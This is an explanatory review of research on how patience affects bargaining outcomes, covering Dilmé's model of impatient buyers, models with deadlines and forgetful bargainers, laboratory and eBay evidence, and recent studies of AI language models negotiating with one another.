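In all these models, a party gains by being patient or seeming patient. *The Role of Discounting in Bargaining with Private Information* (Dilmé, 2023) provides the clearest counterexample. In its model, the seller knows the buyer's discount rate but not how much the buyer values the good. The seller makes all the offers, can change the price at any moment, and can't promise to keep it high. Bargaining ends at a fixed deadline.

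Suppose the seller's cost is 40, the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 160, and the deadline is ten years away. A seller with only one chance to name a price would choose 100, and half of buyers would accept. With ten years to bargain, the seller starts with a price higher than most buyers will pay and gradually lowers it. Buyers with high values buy early because they lose more by waiting.

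Let V be the highest value that the buyer could still have, given that no sale has happened by time t. Two equations determine the price:

p = 40 + e^(−r_S(10 − t)) × (V − 40)/2,

and the price falls at a rate of r_B(V − p) a year.

The first equation comes from the seller's inability to hold out. Just before the deadline, the seller can charge the one-chance price, which is halfway between 40 and V. Earlier, buyers know the seller has plenty of time to cut the price, so the seller must charge less to a buyer of any given value. The second equation makes the buyer with value V indifferent between buying now and waiting a moment longer.

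The running example's buyer, whose value is 100, fares as follows when the seller's discount rate is 5%.

| Buyer's discount rate | Years until the purchase | Price | Buyer's gain in today's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.7 | 63.04 | 29.19 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 60.81 | 29.98 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 59.54 | 30.43 |

The more impatient buyer pays less, buys sooner and gains more, even after discounting the gain at the higher rate. Dilmé traces this to a feedback loop.

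1. An impatient buyer is keener to buy now, so the price has to fall faster to keep buyers with lower values waiting.
2. A refusal becomes stronger evidence that the buyer's value is low. The seller therefore works down through the possible values more quickly and reaches each one earlier.
3. With the deadline further away, the seller has less power to hold out, so the price for a buyer with that value is lower.
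4. A lower price leaves the buyer more to gain, which makes waiting more expensive and speeds up the fall in price again.

The usual result reverses because the buyer's value is hidden. If the seller knew that the value was 100 and made every offer, the price would be 100 however patient the buyer was. The reversal also depends on the seller being unable to commit to a price. If the seller could commit and was at least as impatient as the buyer, it would post a price of 100 at the start and never lower it, so the buyer's patience would again make no difference.

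The seller also has to know that the buyer is impatient. If the seller expected a discount rate of 5% and lowered the price accordingly, a buyer whose rate was secretly 20% would face the same prices and lose more by waiting for them. An impatient buyer in Dilmé's problem wants the seller to know about the impatience, unlike one in Rubinstein's 1985 problem, who wants to hide it.

Patience still helps the seller. In the example, the seller expects to gain 18.20 whatever the buyer's discount rate, and would expect more if the seller's own discount rate were lower. But even a perfectly patient seller would get only the 30 available from a single offer, whereas in Rubinstein's model a perfectly patient seller facing an impatient buyer gets the whole surplus.

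In Dilmé's result, impatience still hurts the buyer, but the falling price more than offsets the harm. The net benefit is small in this example, where quadrupling the buyer's discount rate adds only about 4% to the buyer's gain. The result also requires a finite deadline. As the deadline moves further away, the price approaches 40 for every buyer, as Coase conjectured in 1972 for a monopolist selling durable goods, and neither side's patience affects it.

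The result can also fail when the seller's cost depends on the buyer's value. A customer with a badly damaged machine may value a repair highly but also be expensive to serve. If the one-chance price would lose money on some of these customers, the seller sells to them early at a loss to reach more profitable ones later. A more impatient seller is less willing to do this and starts with a higher price, so greater impatience can leave high-value buyers worse off. Dilmé proves that every buyer gains, or at least does not lose, from being more impatient if the one-chance price always covers the cost of serving the highest-value buyer who remains. Otherwise the effect can go either way, and low-value buyers may still gain because the seller reaches them sooner.

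### Trade now, later or never

Dilmé's buyer can only accept or wait, but in Cramton (1991), *Dynamic Bargaining with Transaction Costs*, the buyer can also make counteroffers or leave. The buyer's value is again private. Both sides discount at the same rate and pay a running cost until they trade or one of them quits. Each can take as long as it likes to reply.

Suppose the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 100, the discount rate is 10%, and the running costs are zero. The seller opens at 62.50, and buyers with values of 85 or more accept. A buyer with a lower value waits before making an offer, and the length of the wait shows the seller how low the value is. For example, a buyer with a value of 70 waits about four years and then offers 55, which splits their surplus of 30 equally. A buyer with a higher value could wait as long and make the same offer, but would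 lose more by waiting. Altogether, delay eliminates about 19% of the possible gains from trade.

Running costs give low-value buyers a reason to leave. When both sides' running costs are equal and very large compared with the cost of discounting, the seller opens at 60. Buyers with values above 80 accept, those between 60 and 80 wait, and those below 60 quit at once because proving their low value would cost more than they could gain. About 22% of the possible gains from trade are lost. Without discounting, no buyer would wait to prove a low value, because delay would cost every buyer the same amount and so couldn't distinguish between them.

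In 1993, Cramton published a correction to the formulas for unequal running costs. In the corrected version, a given difference in running costs matters less when the surplus is larger, because discounting then removes more value. This is consistent with the effect of running costs when both sides know the surplus.

The delays in Cramton's equilibrium depend on a rule that a seller who has named a price can't improve it until the buyer replies, even if the buyer says nothing for four years. Cramton acknowledges that a real seller would be tempted to make a better offer sooner. One possible defense of the rule is that a seller who gave way would lose a reputation for toughness, but such reputations could support many other outcomes too.

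### Losing track of the time

Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, studies what happens when a party can't tell how many rounds remain. This can apply even to a party with a good memory. For example, a union committee's members may know the date but have the same instructions in every round about which offers to accept.

Suppose the seller makes every offer, can ask only for 90 or 60, and has two rounds in which to sell. A buyer who knew which round it was would accept 90 in the last one, because refusing would leave nothing. The seller would therefore ask for 90 from the start and get it. A buyer who can't tell the rounds apart may refuse 90 even in the last one, in the hope of hearing 60 later. If the parties are patient enough, there are three kinds of equilibrium:

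- The seller always asks for 90, and the buyer accepts.
- The seller always asks for 60, because the buyer would be likely enough to refuse 90.
- The seller asks for 90 in the first round and sometimes drops to 60 in the last. The buyer accepts 90 with a probability of 40% each time.

The 40% in the third equilibrium makes the seller indifferent between the two prices in the last round, because it equals the seller's gain of 20 at the lower price divided by the gain of 50 at the higher one. If neither party discounts, the seller asks for 60 in the last round with 29% probability, and the buyer's expected gain is 12.57, compared with 10 from paying 90 at once. The seller's expected gain falls from 50 to 32, and the two parties have a 25.7% chance of never trading.

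Greater patience makes it more likely that no trade happens. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both parties, the chance of no trade is 24.8%. As the buyer becomes more patient, they lose less by refusing a price of 90, so the seller has to offer a price of 60 less often to keep the buyer indifferent. With a very distant deadline, the parties almost always agree eventually, but a sale still takes two and a half rounds on average.

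These effects depend heavily on the seller having only two prices to choose from. If the seller can name any price and plans to make a concession tomorrow, the seller has a reason to offer a slightly smaller one today, which an impatient buyer will accept. Wittbrodt shows that in a two-round game, the seller again takes the whole surplus immediately if the parties discount at all and the seller's offers don't depend on past ones. Equilibria with delay exist in this game only if neither party discounts and the seller's offers can depend on what happened before.

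## Do people and markets behave as the model predicts?

People who bargain in laboratories usually settle closer to an equal split than Rubinstein's model predicts. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) found that more patient people, who lost less by waiting, asked for more and received better offers. But the difference was less than 3.5% of the sum on average, and about half of all opening offers were equal splits. Differences in the fixed cost of each round have had much larger effects. Data from real markets show that delay matters, but it is rarely possible to separate patience from other sources of bargaining power in these data.

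### Making delay costly in a laboratory

At a discount rate of 10% a year, waiting ten minutes for $25 costs a bargainer about 0.005 cents. Nobody would change an offer over that, so experimenters have to create a cost of delay, which they have done in four ways.

| Method | Effect of a refused offer | What it can test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking sum | Cuts the money each party could still get, by a percentage or a fixed amount | Exact predictions, including for unequal discount factors and fixed costs | Nobody actually waits |
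| Risk of termination | May end the game with nothing for either party | The effect of a breakdown risk | Both parties face the same risk, and attitudes to risk affect the result |
| Later payment | Postpones the date on which the parties get their money | Real impatience, including present bias | Nobody knows the other party's discount rate |
| Later bargaining | Postpones the next round itself, for instance by a week | Behavior closest to real negotiations | People drop out between rounds |

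Most experiments have used a shrinking sum, because the experimenter can then choose the discount factors and calculate what the model predicts. Kim and colleagues object that working out how much a sum will shrink is psychologically very different from disliking a wait. The method also builds in constant discounting, so it can't reveal present bias.

### Early tests with shrinking sums

The first results did not support the theory. In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel (1986) found that most first movers in a given game made the same offer, but neither Rubinstein's theory nor equal division explained it.

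Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth (1989) gave people two or three rounds to divide a sum, with discount factors of 0.4 or 0.6. Heggedal and McKay (2024), who later repeated part of the experiment, report in *Discounting in finite-time bargaining experiments* that neither the number of rounds nor the discount factors affected offers as predicted. Responders refused about 15% of opening offers. Zwick and Mak point out in *Gaming with Fairness* that many of the people who refused then proposed a division that gave them less money than they had just turned down, which someone who cares only about money would not do. For example, if a responder's money shrinks to 40% of its value after a refusal, a responder who refuses 45 out of 100 can then get at most 40.

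Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990) removed the deadline, as in Rubinstein's game. Pairs divided 60 Israeli shekels, and the two parties' money shrank at different rates.

| First mover's discount factor | Second mover's discount factor | Predicted share for the first mover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 91% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 18% |

The average final offers were in the opposite order, with the first mover getting the smallest share in the first row and the largest in the last. Equal division of the money explained the results much better than the theory did, and it can also account for the reversed order. After one refusal in the first row, each unit of the sum is worth 0.90 to the first mover and 0.50 to the second, so the first mover needs only 36% of the units for both to end up with the same amount of money. In the last row, the first mover needs 64%.

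Zwick, Rapoport and Howard (1992) replaced the shrinking sum with a risk of termination and obtained similar results.

### Why fixed costs fitted the theory better

Rapoport, Weg and Felsenthal (1990) ran similar experiments in which two parties divided 30 shekels and each round cost them a fixed amount. In the unequal games, a round cost one party 0.10 shekels and the other 2.50 in the first experiment, and 0.20 and 3.00 in the second. Rubinstein's model predicts that the party with the lower cost takes everything, or nearly everything if the other party makes the first offer. With experience, the low-cost parties generally got what the model predicted. If people simply insisted on fairness, they should have resisted these divisions at least as strongly as the less unequal ones in the discounting experiment.

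Zwick and Mak explain the difference by how refusing an offer affects inequality. When the sum shrinks by a percentage, the weaker party can keep refusing until both have almost nothing and are therefore nearly equal. With fixed costs, each refusal costs the stronger party 0.10 and the weaker party 2.50, so the weaker party falls another 2.40 behind.

An experiment by Weg and Zwick (1994) supports this explanation. Pairs divided $20, and each round cost one party $0.10 and the other $2.00. In half of the games, either party could also quit, which left both with nothing except the costs they had already run up. In theory, the option to quit makes no difference, because the weaker party would rather accept a small gain than quit. But when the players had some experience and the low-cost party went first, that party got at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the option and in none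 of the games with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games, but having the option was enough to moderate the demands.

People's insistence on fairness also depended on what it cost. Zwick and Chen (1999) varied the cost of refusing an offer in games where two parties divided 50 Hong Kong dollars. The party with the higher cost was less likely to refuse an offer and then ask for less when its own cost was larger, and more likely to do so when its opponent's cost was larger. Rubinstein's model doesn't predict this, because only which party has the higher cost should matter.

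In the 1990 experiments that supported the fixed-cost prediction, the higher cost was at least 15 times the lower one. They therefore provide little evidence for the model's more surprising claim that a party with a cost of 0.10 takes everything from a party with a cost of 0.11. Zwick and Chen's results give some reason to doubt that claim.

### Paying people later

Paola Manzini (2001) ran the first bargaining experiment in which people really had to wait for their money. As Kim and colleagues describe it, she first measured each person's discount factor and then had pairs play a two-round game. An agreement in the first round paid out the next day, and one in the second paid out a month later. Proposers knew their opponent's measured discount factor, but their offers were basically uncorrelated with it. Manzini concluded that bargaining had distracted people from thinking about time.

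Kim and colleagues assigned people different delays instead of measuring who was patient. They recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, who divided $50 by making alternating offers. The bargaining took place in one session of about an hour and a half, but each refused offer postponed payment by a week for some bargainers and a month for others. If a bargainer with weekly delays and one with monthly delays agreed after two refusals, the first would be paid in two weeks and the second in two months.

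Each refusal also carried a 25% chance of ending the game with nothing for either side. This kept games short and gave even very patient people a reason to agree. Everyone played ten games against changing opponents and was paid for one game, which the computer chose at random. The computer also chose who made the first offer in each game.

Both parties knew the delays, which the researchers assigned at random. The weekly and monthly groups should therefore have been similar in generosity, cleverness and real patience. If the weekly bargainers did better, the difference in delay was the likely reason.

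There were three treatments, with 18 sessions in total:

- **Weekly against monthly.** The weekly bargainer loses less by refusing, and so should do better whether people discount at a constant rate or are present-biased.
- **Weekly against monthly, with an extra week for both.** Even an immediate agreement pays out only after a week. The weekly bargainer should still do better.
- **Weekly against weekly, with an extra week for one.** Under constant discounting, the extra week should make no difference. Under present bias, the person with the extra week should do better.

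Under the third prediction, the person who has to wait an extra week for payment gains an advantage. Without the extra week, refusing the opening offer means giving up money today, which a present-biased person particularly dislikes. The person with the extra week only exchanges a payment in one week for a payment in two, which is easier to do, so the other side has to offer more.

The table gives the average share that people demanded in their opening offers.

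| Treatment | Bargainer | All ten games | First five | Last five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly against monthly | Weekly | 54.1% | 53.5% | 54.7% |
| | Monthly | 52.1% | 52.7% | 51.5% |
| The same, with an extra week for both | Weekly | 53.2% | 52.8% | 53.5% |
| | Monthly | 53.2% | 53.5% | 52.9% |
| Weekly against weekly, with an extra week for one | No extra week | 51.9% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| | Extra week | 53.3% | 53.9% | 52.7% |

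In the first treatment, weekly bargainers asked for more than the other group and proposed fewer equal splits. The difference between the two groups' offers was statistically significant (p = 0.001) and grew with experience, but even in the last five games it was only 3.2 percentage points, or $1.60 out of $50.

When both parties had to wait an extra week, weekly and monthly bargainers demanded the same amount on average. But among people who asked for more than half, weekly bargainers still asked for more. They also refused equal splits more often, 8% of the time against 2% for monthly bargainers. Kim and colleagues regard this as weak support for the theory, and suggest that the extra week may have made the difference in delays less noticeable.

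### The evidence for present bias

In the third treatment, people with the extra week demanded more, which present bias predicts but constant discounting does not. They also refused equal splits more often, again 8% of the time compared with 2%. The difference in demands was highly significant, but it narrowed from 2.0 to 0.8 percentage points over the ten games.

Fairness could produce the same pattern. If one person gets $25 today and the other gets $25 next week, some people may feel that the second deserves a little more. Kim and colleagues argue that if fairness were the cause, the people paid first would often have offered more than half. Few did (almost 9% in the first five games and 4% in the last five), so fairness is probably not the whole explanation, though it could still be part of it.

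In one comparison, all the opponents were weekly bargainers with an extra week. Monthly bargainers who also had the extra week demanded more from them than weekly bargainers without it (53.2% against 51.9%). Constant discounting and the simple β model of present bias both predict the opposite. A discount rate that falls smoothly with the length of the delay could explain the result, but Kim and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

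The experiment tests how people weigh different payment dates when they decide everything on one day. The rounds were only minutes apart, so it doesn't test the theory of bargainers whose plans change between rounds.

Kim and colleagues also measured some participants' own patience after the games. More patient people tended to demand more, but the relationship was very weak and mostly not significant, which is closer to what Manzini found. A proposer's offer should depend mainly on how much the opponent would lose by refusing, and here the proposer could see the opponent's delay but not their discount rate.

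### Was the effect smaller than the theory predicts?

An advantage of 2 to 3 percentage points is much smaller than the difference between the model's prices of 80 and 70, but the 25% termination risk shrinks the advantage that the model predicts. When both sides share a risk that talks will break down, their difference in patience matters less. If people in the first treatment did not discount at all, the model would predict a demand of 57.1% from every opening proposer. If everyone valued money in proportion to its amount and discounted at 10% a year, weekly bargainers would demand 57.8% and monthly ones 56.7%. This predicted gap of 1.1 points is smaller than the gap that Kim and colleagues observed.

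Students in laboratories often appear much more impatient than that. Heggedal and McKay measured their participants' average discount factors as 0.870 for a week and 0.836 for a month. These figures imply strong present bias, since participants discounted far more for the first week than for the next three combined. The corresponding β model would predict demands of about 66% and 60%, a gap of between 5 and 6 points.

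The observed gap is therefore within the range implied by reasonable assumptions about impatience. The theory is less accurate about the overall level of demands. It predicts that first movers would ask for at least 57%, but they asked for 53% on average.

About 75% of opening offers led to immediate agreement, and about 90% of games ended in agreement before the computer terminated them. The theory predicts that everyone will agree at once.

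### Comparing the methods

Heggedal and McKay tested whether the way an experiment penalizes delay affects its results. In their main experiment, 300 students in Oslo and Copenhagen played 1,500 games of two or three rounds. For some, refusing an offer shrank the sum to be split, and for others it postponed payment. In a smaller online experiment, 100 people waited a week for the next round.

The table compares the share offered to the responder with the model's prediction. It lists the proposer's discount factor or delay first, then the responder's.

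| Method | Rounds | Discount factors or delays | Predicted offer | Average offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking sum | 3 | 0.6, 0.4 | 16% | 43.4% |
| | 2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 40% | 42.3% |
| | 2 | 0.6, 0.6 | 60% | 45.4% |
| Later payment | 3 | week, month | 10.9% | 44.5% |
| | 2 | week, month | 83.6% | 46.4% |
| | 2 | week, week | 87.0% | 49.5% |
| Later bargaining | 3 | week, week | 9.5% | 44.4% |
| | 2 | week, week | 89.3% | 45.6% |

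The model predicts that adding a third round will have a large effect, because the first proposer then also makes the last offer. With later payment, the predicted offer falls from 83.6% to 10.9%, but the average offer fell by only 1.9 points. None of the three methods produced a significant effect.

Making the responder more patient raised the average offer by 3.1 points, both with a shrinking sum and with later payment. The model predicted increases of 20 points for the shrinking sum and 3.4 for later payment. The evidence is mixed, since only two of the four statistical tests were significant for each method. If the effect is real, people noticed which side lost less by waiting but adjusted their offers by about the same amount whether that side's advantage was large or small.

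Responders refused 28% to 36% of opening offers when payment came later, compared with 12% to 23% when the sum shrank. Heggedal and McKay suggest that people refused more often when payment came later because they were less sure how patient their opponents were. The results of the online experiment are harder to interpret because about half of the participants dropped out before finishing, and a computer then answered for them.

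Zwick and Mak suggest why people might respond to patience but ignore the number of rounds. They distinguish advantages that a bargainer brings to the negotiation, such as low costs, from advantages that come from the rules, such as making the last offer. The first kind is easier to see and to defend as fair. Their distinction fits the comparison by Heggedal and McKay, but not the 1990 discounting experiment, in which first movers got a smaller share when they were the more patient party. Zwick and Mak attribute the theory's failure there to the weaker party's ability to reduce both sides' money to nothing.

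### Fairness, learning or caution?

Equal splits are common in all these experiments, but a simple taste for equality can't explain all the results. The same kinds of people who split a shrinking sum equally accepted very unequal divisions when each round had a fixed cost. Zwick and Mak conclude that people care about both money and fairness, and that the situation determines how far they can act on their concern for fairness.

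An equal split can also be the best choice for a selfish proposer. In the first treatment of *Patience Is Power*, a weekly bargainer who offered an equal split could expect the opponent to accept about 95.5% of the time, which alone made the offer worth $23.88. Weekly bargainers earned $23.76 on average, before any allowance for delay. Asking for more than half gained them nothing on average, because opponents often refused. Proposers who offer half because they expect such refusals are cautious rather than generous, and their beliefs may be correct. Fairness, or a mistaken hope of a better offer, is then needed only to explain why some responders refuse.

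Another explanation is that people start with habits from everyday life and learn slowly. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) defends this view. In a simulation of take-it-or-leave-it offers over $40, players needed about 5,000 repetitions to move far from their initial division, while laboratory experiments often allow about ten. The theory had done fairly well in earlier experiments with equally patient players, including the one on outside options.

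Binmore, Swierzbinski and Tomlinson looked for learning among unequally patient players in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* (2007). One player had a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.8, and after each refusal a coin toss decided who would make the next offer. The total they shared depended on the agreement they reached. For instance, they could agree on 4 units each, or on 8 for player 1 and 2 for player 2. The model predicts 8 and 2 if player 1 is more patient, and 4 each if player 2 is.

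Participants first played eight practice games against a computer that steered them toward one of these two outcomes. They then played 16 games against each other. If people learn to bargain strategically, they should move toward the model's prediction wherever they start.

Players moved steadily toward the model's prediction in only one case, when the computer had steered them toward the unequal outcome in practice games and the model predicted 4 each. Players steered toward equality moved little or not at all when the model predicted 8 and 2. Even players steered toward 8 and 2 stayed at about 7 and 2.5 when the model also predicted 8 and 2.

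In the successful case, the predicted outcome was also the equal split, so players who cared about fairness would have moved in the same direction. That weakens the case as evidence for the theory. The experimenters conclude that learning, rationality and fairness all matter. They could predict how much opening offers changed by assuming that people respond to recent agreements but tend to refuse unequal offers.

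Binmore and Swierzbinski show that a few slow learners could have large effects. In their model, half of the players start out attached to an outcome they regard as fair, and most of them may switch to strategic play after a refusal. The other players then do best to adapt to them. The model reproduces the main patterns in the data, but Binmore and Swierzbinski assume that players give up the outcome they started with less readily in some treatments. Because this assumption makes the model so flexible, its good fit shows only that the explanation is possible.

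Other experiments give mixed evidence on learning. The advantage of weekly over monthly bargainers grew from 0.8 points in the first five games to 3.2 in the last five, but Heggedal and McKay found no trend over ten games. Zwick and Chen found that high-cost players gradually learned to accept unequal divisions.

Rubinstein doesn't think bargaining experiments can refute his model. As Zwick and Mak recount, he compares economic models to fables, which offer a lesson about real life without predicting it. This defense is reasonable if the model is meant to explain why patience might matter, but it doesn't help an economist who wants to use the formula to predict a wage or set patent damages.

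### Haggling on eBay

Real negotiators have more experience than students and often more at stake. But researchers usually can't observe their costs, values or discount rates, so field studies test the theory less directly.

Backus, Blake, Larsen and Tadelis (2020) collected data on tens of millions of negotiations from eBay's Best Offer platform, where buyers and sellers can exchange offers. According to Heggedal and McKay, Backus et al. found behavior consistent with a model of bargaining under private information. They also found signs that people respond to concessions with their own and like to meet in the middle.

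Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used the same data to study how long people take to reply. Offers on the platform last 48 hours. Sellers took 5.4 hours on average to make a counteroffer and buyers took 6.1. Slow replies may be linked to other features of a deal, such as an unusual item, so to isolate the effect of delay, Fong and Waisman used each person's behavior in an earlier negotiation with someone else over a different item. They assume this earlier behavior reflects things like how much time the person was spending online and is unrelated to the current deal.

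When sellers took twice as long to reply, buyers became 1.7 percentage points less likely to make a counteroffer and 1.9 points more likely to give up. The chance of a sale fell by 1.3 points, and the final price rose by $0.74 relative to the buyer's first offer. When buyers took twice as long, sellers made fewer counteroffers and accepted 1.3 points more often, but the delay had no such effect on the price.

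Ordinary discounting of money can't explain these responses. At 10% a year, waiting six hours for a gain of $30 costs about a fifth of a cent, yet the effects appeared even for items listed below $30. Fong and Waisman think a slow reply is a signal. A seller who is in no hurry probably has little to gain from the sale, perhaps because they value the item highly. A slow reply could also signal patience, and the two explanations can't be distinguished with these data.

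### Splitting the difference and ransoming captives

Keniston and colleagues (2024) examined negotiations from several real-world settings and found that people commonly split the difference between two offers. Bargaining power could still matter, because the midpoint between two offers need not be the midpoint between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. If the seller in the running example asks for 95 and the buyer offers 65, splitting the difference gives a price of 80, and the seller gets two-thirds of the surplus. Patience could affect the price through the offers people make before they split the difference.

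Ambrus, Chaney and Salitskiy (2018) studied records of ransoms that negotiators paid to Barbary pirates in Algiers for thousands of captives between 1575 and 1692. To identify the effect of delay, they used the distances between the captives' home towns, the cities where the negotiating teams were based and the ports from which ships sailed to Algiers. According to Fong and Waisman, longer delays led to lower ransoms.

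A falling ransom fits models in which a seller doesn't know how much the buyer values the good and gradually lowers the price. The finding therefore concerns the effect of delay when one side has private information, and it doesn't show that more patient families paid less. The records also cover only successful negotiations. Kim and colleagues consider the field evidence on patience suggestive at best.

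### Why a bargaining weight is not a discount rate

Suppose an economist observes a sale at 80 and knows that the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 100. The seller received two-thirds of the surplus, so the economist estimates the seller's bargaining weight as two-thirds. The buyer may be twice as impatient as the seller, but earlier versions of the model give the same price for other reasons, even if both parties discount at 5% a year.

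| Possible explanation | Price with very short rounds |
|---|---|
| The buyer's discount rate is 10% instead of 5% | 80 |
| The buyer takes twice as long to reply | 80 |
| The seller makes two-thirds of the offers, chosen at random | 80 |
| The talks cost the buyer 1 more per year than the seller | 80 |
| The seller could gain 40 by selling to someone else | 80 |
| The seller's cost is really 60, and the economist has misjudged it | 80 |

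The explanations lead to different predictions. If the price is high because the seller has a rival offer, it will fall when that offer disappears. If it is high because the buyer is slow to reply, hiring a faster negotiator would lower it. A bargaining weight estimated in one market may therefore be a poor guide to another market, or to the same market after its rules change.

Fong and Waisman find that eBay buyers respond to slow replies by abandoning the negotiation, while sellers respond by conceding. This may be because buyers have more bargaining power, but the data don't show whether that power comes from greater patience, placing a lower value on the item or having better alternatives.

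To measure the effect of patience, an economist needs to change how much one party loses by waiting while keeping everything else the same. Kim and colleagues did this by assigning payment delays at random. In a market, a rise in one firm's borrowing costs might serve, if it did not also affect the firm's other costs, how much it values the trade, or its alternatives. Even then, the change in price would show only the effect of a difference in patience, not that patience explained the whole original split.

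### Language models as bargainers

Researchers have also tested AI language models in versions of the game. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) collected about 33,700 bargaining games among 13 models, with discount factors from 0.8 to 1 and sums from 100 to 1,000,000. In some games, the models could send written messages with their offers. No model did best against every opponent. In a separate comparison with people, opening offers influenced human responders more than model responders. The correlation between the opening offer and the first proposer's final payoff was 0.63 when a model made the offer to a person and 0.18 when a person made it to a model.

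Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested more directly whether patience affects the division. They ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds. Both knew the two discount factors, but only the buyer knew how strong demand was. When the buyer's factor was 0.4 and the seller's was 0.9, buyers received 40.2% of the surplus on average, compared with a theoretical benchmark of about 13%. With the factors reversed, they received 70.9%, compared with a benchmark of about 91%. The models favored the patient side much more than the students did, but still divided the surplus more evenly than the theory predicts. They also took almost three rounds on average to agree, compared with a benchmark of 1.25.

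The experimental conditions explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained portion. Much of the unexplained variation may reflect differences between companies' AI models. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers received 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models and 70% with Alibaba's. A firm can also instruct its model to bargain as if the firm were more patient than it is. When the true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average as sellers when told it was 0.9.
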